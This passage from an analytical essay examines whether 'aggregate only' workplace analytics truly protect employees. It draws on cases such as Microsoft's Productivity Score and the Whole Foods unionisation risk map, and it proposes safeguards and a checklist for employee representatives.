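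Qualtrics sells listening software, so it benefits if customers accept the distinction, but that doesn't make the distinction wrong. The listening described in the webinar is also monitoring in the broad sense, and what Granger calls monitoring is closer to surveillance. A bigger difficulty is that openness, aggregation and freedom from punishment don't always occur together.

IDA's *Employees were not informed about sensors under the desk* describes a company where members of IDA, a Danish union for engineers, found sensors under their desks. The company only wanted cleaners to skip unused desks and had no plan to punish anyone, but it hadn't told the staff, and it soon removed the sensors after an uproar. By contrast, when pharmacist Lannie Duong's employer timed her appointments, the timing was no secret by the time it came up in her reviews, but Granger would presumably still call it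 monitoring because of the consequences for her. It would also be hard to describe as listening what the grocery chain Whole Foods did, even though it scored entire stores rather than individuals for the risk that staff would unionise.

Even the webinar leaves a chat log with people's names in it. Depending on how the company uses that log, it could go from only listening to monitoring individuals within a year.

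### The records behind the statistics

A company that publishes only averages usually keeps the individual records behind them, and it may have reason to open them later.

The most ordinary reason for looking at an individual's messages is an investigation. Aware, a company that sells software for analysing Slack, Teams and Zoom, advertises a view of "trending topics and themes" and, in the same listing, a message archive that users can search by author. Both features have legitimate uses, but an employee who has heard only about the themes would misunderstand what the employer can do.

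Lawsuits can also expose records. In the United States, a company that expects to be sued must keep relevant records, even those it was scheduled to delete, and the other side can then demand them. Sometimes employees want the records kept. According to Manatt, the Meta employees who sued over their layoffs asked the judge to order the company to preserve all data, presumably because it might show how Meta had chosen them.

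A security failure can expose records without anyone intending it. The tracking data that Meta accidentally exposed to its whole workforce in June 2026 included transcriptions, according to Quartz.

An employer that reports only on groups can also start reporting on individuals later. Amazon used to share data on office badge swipes only in aggregate. In 2023 it gave employees and their managers a dashboard of the days each person had come in, to enforce a rule of three office days a week, according to KUOW's *Amazon starts tracking employee badge swipes to enforce return-to-office policy*. The badge readers already recorded who came in, so Amazon didn't need to install anything at the doors. The dashboard didn't account for paid time off, so someone back from holiday might have to explain their absence.

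Employers can fairly reply that they need many of these records anyway. A mail server has to store mail, and software that calculates a team average from existing calendars may create no new record of anyone. A file that only an investigator can open, for a stated reason, threatens Marta much less than a page her manager reads every Monday. The reply is weaker for records that exist only because of the analysis, such as a meeting transcript or an estimate of someone's mood. Pettit's worry about unused power also remains if one executive can decide to show these records to managers.

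### Applying a group's pattern to one person

Deleting Jonas's records wouldn't fully protect him either, because, as Barocas and Nissenbaum argued, a company can learn about him from other people. Suppose it studies past resignations and publishes the finding that, among employees whose managers cancelled three one-to-one meetings in a quarter, 30 per cent resigned within a year, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Nobody is named in the finding, but Jonas's manager remembers cancelling three meetings with him and may now hesitate to give him the next big project.

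A trained model makes this easier. It takes a row of facts about a person and returns a probability, so anyone who can run it needs only Jonas's row to get a prediction about him, even if the company trained it entirely on other people's data. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, since it hides only Jonas's own contribution to the training data.

In the same interview, Granger similarly says that to predict who will perform well, leave or make an extra effort, an employer should combine behavioural data and metadata with survey answers and written comments, because all three together give "much better prediction". He adds that the employer must be open about this and use the data to improve employees' experience first. But predicting who will leave means making predictions about individuals. Unless the company combines the three sources only at team level, it has to link each person's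 calendar to their survey answers, which it couldn't do if the survey were anonymous.

Such predictions are often poor. Even in this example, seven in ten people with three cancelled meetings stay. Employers can also use group findings well, and this one is a good reason to tell managers to stop cancelling meetings. The company should therefore not suppress the finding, but it should rule out running the model on individuals, and preferably not keep a model that can be run on them.

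Some team scores are averages of individual predictions. California's AB 1883 probably forbids scoring mood this way, but not resignation risk. An administrator might need only one more permission to see the individual predictions.

### Harm to a group

A map that Whole Foods used in 2020 shows how a statistic can hurt people without identifying any of them. Computer Weekly's *Amazon’s Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports, based on documents seen by Business Insider, that the company gave each of its 510 stores a risk score. The score combined more than two dozen metrics, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity, calls to a human resources tip line and distance from a union office. The map also tracked local unemployment and poverty.

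Minimum group sizes and added noise hide individuals, but Whole Foods wanted to know about its stores. The company had more than 95,000 employees, so the average store had far more people than any minimum group size in common use. Noise would have helped little, because it barely changes the figures for groups that large.

The stated purpose was to direct resources to the stores with the highest need and deal with problems "before they become problematic". Whole Foods didn't explain what the resources were. They could have gone towards fixing a store's rotas, which would have benefited its staff, or towards hiring consultants who campaign against unions. American companies spent at least $100 million on such consultants between 2014 and 2017, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Whole Foods said that an overwhelming majority of its staff preferred a direct relationship with the company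 to union representation.

The staff of a high-scoring store stood to lose a fair chance to organise, which they could do only together. The use of tip-line calls is especially troubling because, if more calls raised a store's score, an employee who reported a problem was also helping to mark colleagues as a risk.

According to Rutgers, a leaked memo shows that Amazon's employee relations staff wanted people and money for a wider effort to map at least 40 sets of data. About half related to unions or to employee issues such as mandatory overtime and safety incidents, and one was called "Whole Foods Market Activism/Unionization Efforts". The memo is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of what they did with any system they built.

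A group statistic can also be used to judge the person most associated with the group, such as its manager. If a team of six gets a poor engagement score, the manager's boss will probably blame the manager, but scores from small teams are an unreliable basis for this. Suppose that all of a company's managers are equally good, and that each employee has a 75 per cent chance of answering a survey question favourably. In teams of six, about 17 managers in 100 would get a favourable answer from half of their team or fewer, just by chance. In teams of 60, practically none would. A manager with an unlucky score may then try to find out which of the six gave the unfavourable answers.

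Still, managers have power over their staff, and an upward survey is one of the few ways staff can report a manager who bullies them. Hiding every team's figure would protect bad managers along with unlucky ones. It seems fairer to combine several surveys before judging anyone, and to treat one poor score as a reason to ask questions.

### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft launched Productivity Score in autumn 2020 to measure how well organisations used its software. Microsoft (2020) said it was "not a work monitoring tool". But an administrator could open a list headed "People in your organization", which Office Watch reproduced. The list named each person and showed their country, when they had last been active, and on how many of the last 28 days they had sent email, used chat or posted to Yammer, an internal social network.

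In its defence, Microsoft pointed out that the product aggregated user data over 28 days and that customers could anonymise or remove names. But the product aggregated each person's data separately, so an administrator might see that Jonas had sent email on 19 days, though not on which ones.

Wolfie Christl, the researcher who documented watchlists in security software, called Microsoft's software a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool". Cuthbertson (2020), in *Microsoft tool lets employers watch staff and award ‘productivity scores’*, quotes his objection that Microsoft would get to define "highly arbitrary metrics" affecting millions of employees. Cuthbertson also reports that the software ranked employees in a league table. Microsoft replied that it had only ever scored organisations. But employers can easily turn a list of names with numbers beside them into a ranking, whatever the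 software's designers intended.

The company gave way within about a week. On 1 December, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing user names and would report measures of communication, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility only for the organisation as a whole. This was a real improvement because administrators could no longer use the page to look up how often a colleague sent email, and customers were protected without having to do anything.

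But the announcement changed what one product displayed and left much of the underlying data unchanged. Three technical measures, including network connectivity, kept device identifiers, which can point to a person if each laptop has one user. Microsoft retired those measures from the score in early 2026. Separate usage reports, available to many of the same administrators, kept showing names by default until September 2021, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Manage Anonymized User Data in Microsoft 365 Usage Reports* (2021). Since then, a global administrator has been able to restore the names by clearing one checkbox.

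Microsoft also loosened its original limit to data on whole organisations, though it kept its promise not to show data on individuals. It renamed the product Adoption Score in 2022 and repeated that nobody could use it to see an individual's data (Mackie, 2022, *Microsoft Adoption Score Product Replaces Productivity Score for Tracking Microsoft 365 Apps*). Two months later, it announced that customers could filter some of the results by department or city, with a minimum of ten people (Bell, 2022, *Introducing new capabilities in Adoption Score for IT admins and adoption specialists*).

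Adoption Score can also prompt employees to change their habits. According to Microsoft, an administrator can have Outlook show a message to people who haven't been using cloud attachments when they are about to attach a file. The administrator doesn't learn who received it, but the software has to examine each person's behaviour to choose the recipients. Whether that counts as surveillance depends on what else the company can do with the same data.

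### Separating groups from individuals, layer by layer

Productivity Score removed names only at the last stage, when someone viewed the results. An employer can separate people's identities from their data earlier, starting at collection, so that it never receives individual records that someone could later reopen.

One method lets a company calculate a total without seeing the numbers in it. Suppose Marta, Jonas and Ines worked 4, 6 and 11 hours outside normal hours last week. Each pair of laptops agrees on a secret random number, which one laptop adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

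| Laptop | True hours | Shared random numbers | What the employer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 4 | +30 (with Jonas), +50 (with Ines) | 84 |
| Jonas | 6 | −30 (with Marta), +12 (with Ines) | −12 |
| Ines | 11 | −50 (with Marta), −12 (with Jonas) | −51 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the employer gets the correct average of 7 hours but can't tell who worked 11. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google described a practical version in 2017, with far larger random numbers and a way to handle devices that drop out. The employer would still need to add noise to the totals to prevent anyone from working out one person's hours by subtracting one total from another. It would also have to avoid installing other software on the laptops that reports the same hours directly.

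A system that reports only on groups can still collect data on individuals. EPIC's *Microsoft Developing Workplace Surveillance System to ‘Score’ Meeting Productivity* (2020) drew attention to a patent application for a system that would give each meeting a "quality score". The system would rate the meeting, not the people in it, but would do so by monitoring their body language and facial expressions. Reporting only a group score does little for someone who objects to a camera analysing their face.

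Early deletion is the main protection for stored data. IDA suggests that the Danish company could have deleted its desk data each morning after the cleaners had been, or put the sensors where they didn't measure individuals. A company that wants quarterly figures on late work could similarly keep each week's team total and delete the individual rows. It then couldn't correct mistakes in old totals or analyze old data in new ways, although the second limitation is part of the appeal for employees. Deleting original messages early is riskier because they may be the only evidence of harassment. The company can keep those in a restricted archive and still delete the copies and scores made for analysis.

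### Outside custodians and the companies they share data with

Access is easier to control if the employer doesn't hold the individual records. A survey firm, a university or a body appointed jointly by the employer and works council could keep them and return only statistics. The contract would have to forbid the custodian from giving individual records to the employer, even on request, since the employer is probably paying the custodian. The custodian would also have to avoid sharing the data with anyone else, and the best evidence on how software suppliers treat worker data is discouraging.

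*Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents the investigation of nine monitoring platforms that the Associated Press later reported. According to Northeastern University, they included Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. The researchers signed up as an employer, set up the services and tracked where the data went.

All nine products sent identifying information, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies within a single session. Kaplan and colleagues counted 121 instances, 76 of which involved managers' own data. The recipients included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the advertising company AppLovin. The products also sent information about online activity, such as device details and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, and each product contacted between 14 and 54 of them. Only two of the nine suppliers named any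 recipients in their public policies, and both lists were incomplete. Three of the products could collect a worker's precise location at any time, even with the app in the background.

The study shows that the nine products sent data to outside companies, but not what those companies did with it. Some, such as the payments company Stripe, may have needed the data to provide a service. ABC News's figure of "hundreds" of outside data brokers and technology companies may be too high, because one company can own several of the 145 domains. The products also track individuals openly, so a firm that specialises in confidential surveys might handle data better. But an employer that relied on the suppliers' policies would have missed most of the sharing, so a custodian's assurances need a technical test.

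Kaplan and colleagues want lawmakers to ban selling or sharing worker data and keeping it indefinitely. The ban on sharing would need an exception for independent custodians, because otherwise employers would have to keep the records themselves.

### Logged queries and limits on use

Whoever holds the records can limit queries to a fixed list and log each one, so that a reviewer can notice attempts at differencing. Tony Redmond of Office 365 for IT Pros published the log entry created when he made names visible in Microsoft 365's usage reports. It shows his account, the time, and the setting's old and new values, but not his reason for the change. Such an entry would protect employees better if the administrator had to state a reason and the system automatically sent a copy to the employees' representatives.

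The last layer is a rule that nobody may use the data in decisions about individuals, including appraisals, promotions and dismissals. If the other layers fail and a manager sees Jonas's figure, the rule still forbids the manager to act on it. However, Jonas would have trouble proving that the manager had acted on it, and a court may not always enforce the rule. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court heard the case of a foundry worker whose employer accused him of leaving before a shift and claiming pay for it. The court held that a works agreement couldn't stop judges from considering video from the gate. An employer can promise not to use monitoring data as evidence, but the promise may not protect employees accused of serious misconduct.

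### A test for "aggregate only"

An employee representative who hears that a system is "aggregate only" could ask the employer these questions. The questions should cover the whole system, including the supplier's copies, not just the page managers see.

1. Does the system combine data over people, or only over days for the same person?
2. What is the most detailed record that anyone keeps, where is it, and when do they delete it?
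3. Does the software score each person before it calculates the group's figure, and could someone run the same model on one employee?
4. Who can get from a group's figure to a name? Ask an administrator to demonstrate every step.
5. Which outside companies receive data? Ask for a test of the network traffic as well as the supplier's list.
6. Who outside management reads the query log, and who hears when an administrator changes a privacy setting or lowers the minimum group size?
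7. What may the company decide about a team, its site or its manager because of the figure, and will it put those limits in an agreement that it can't change alone?
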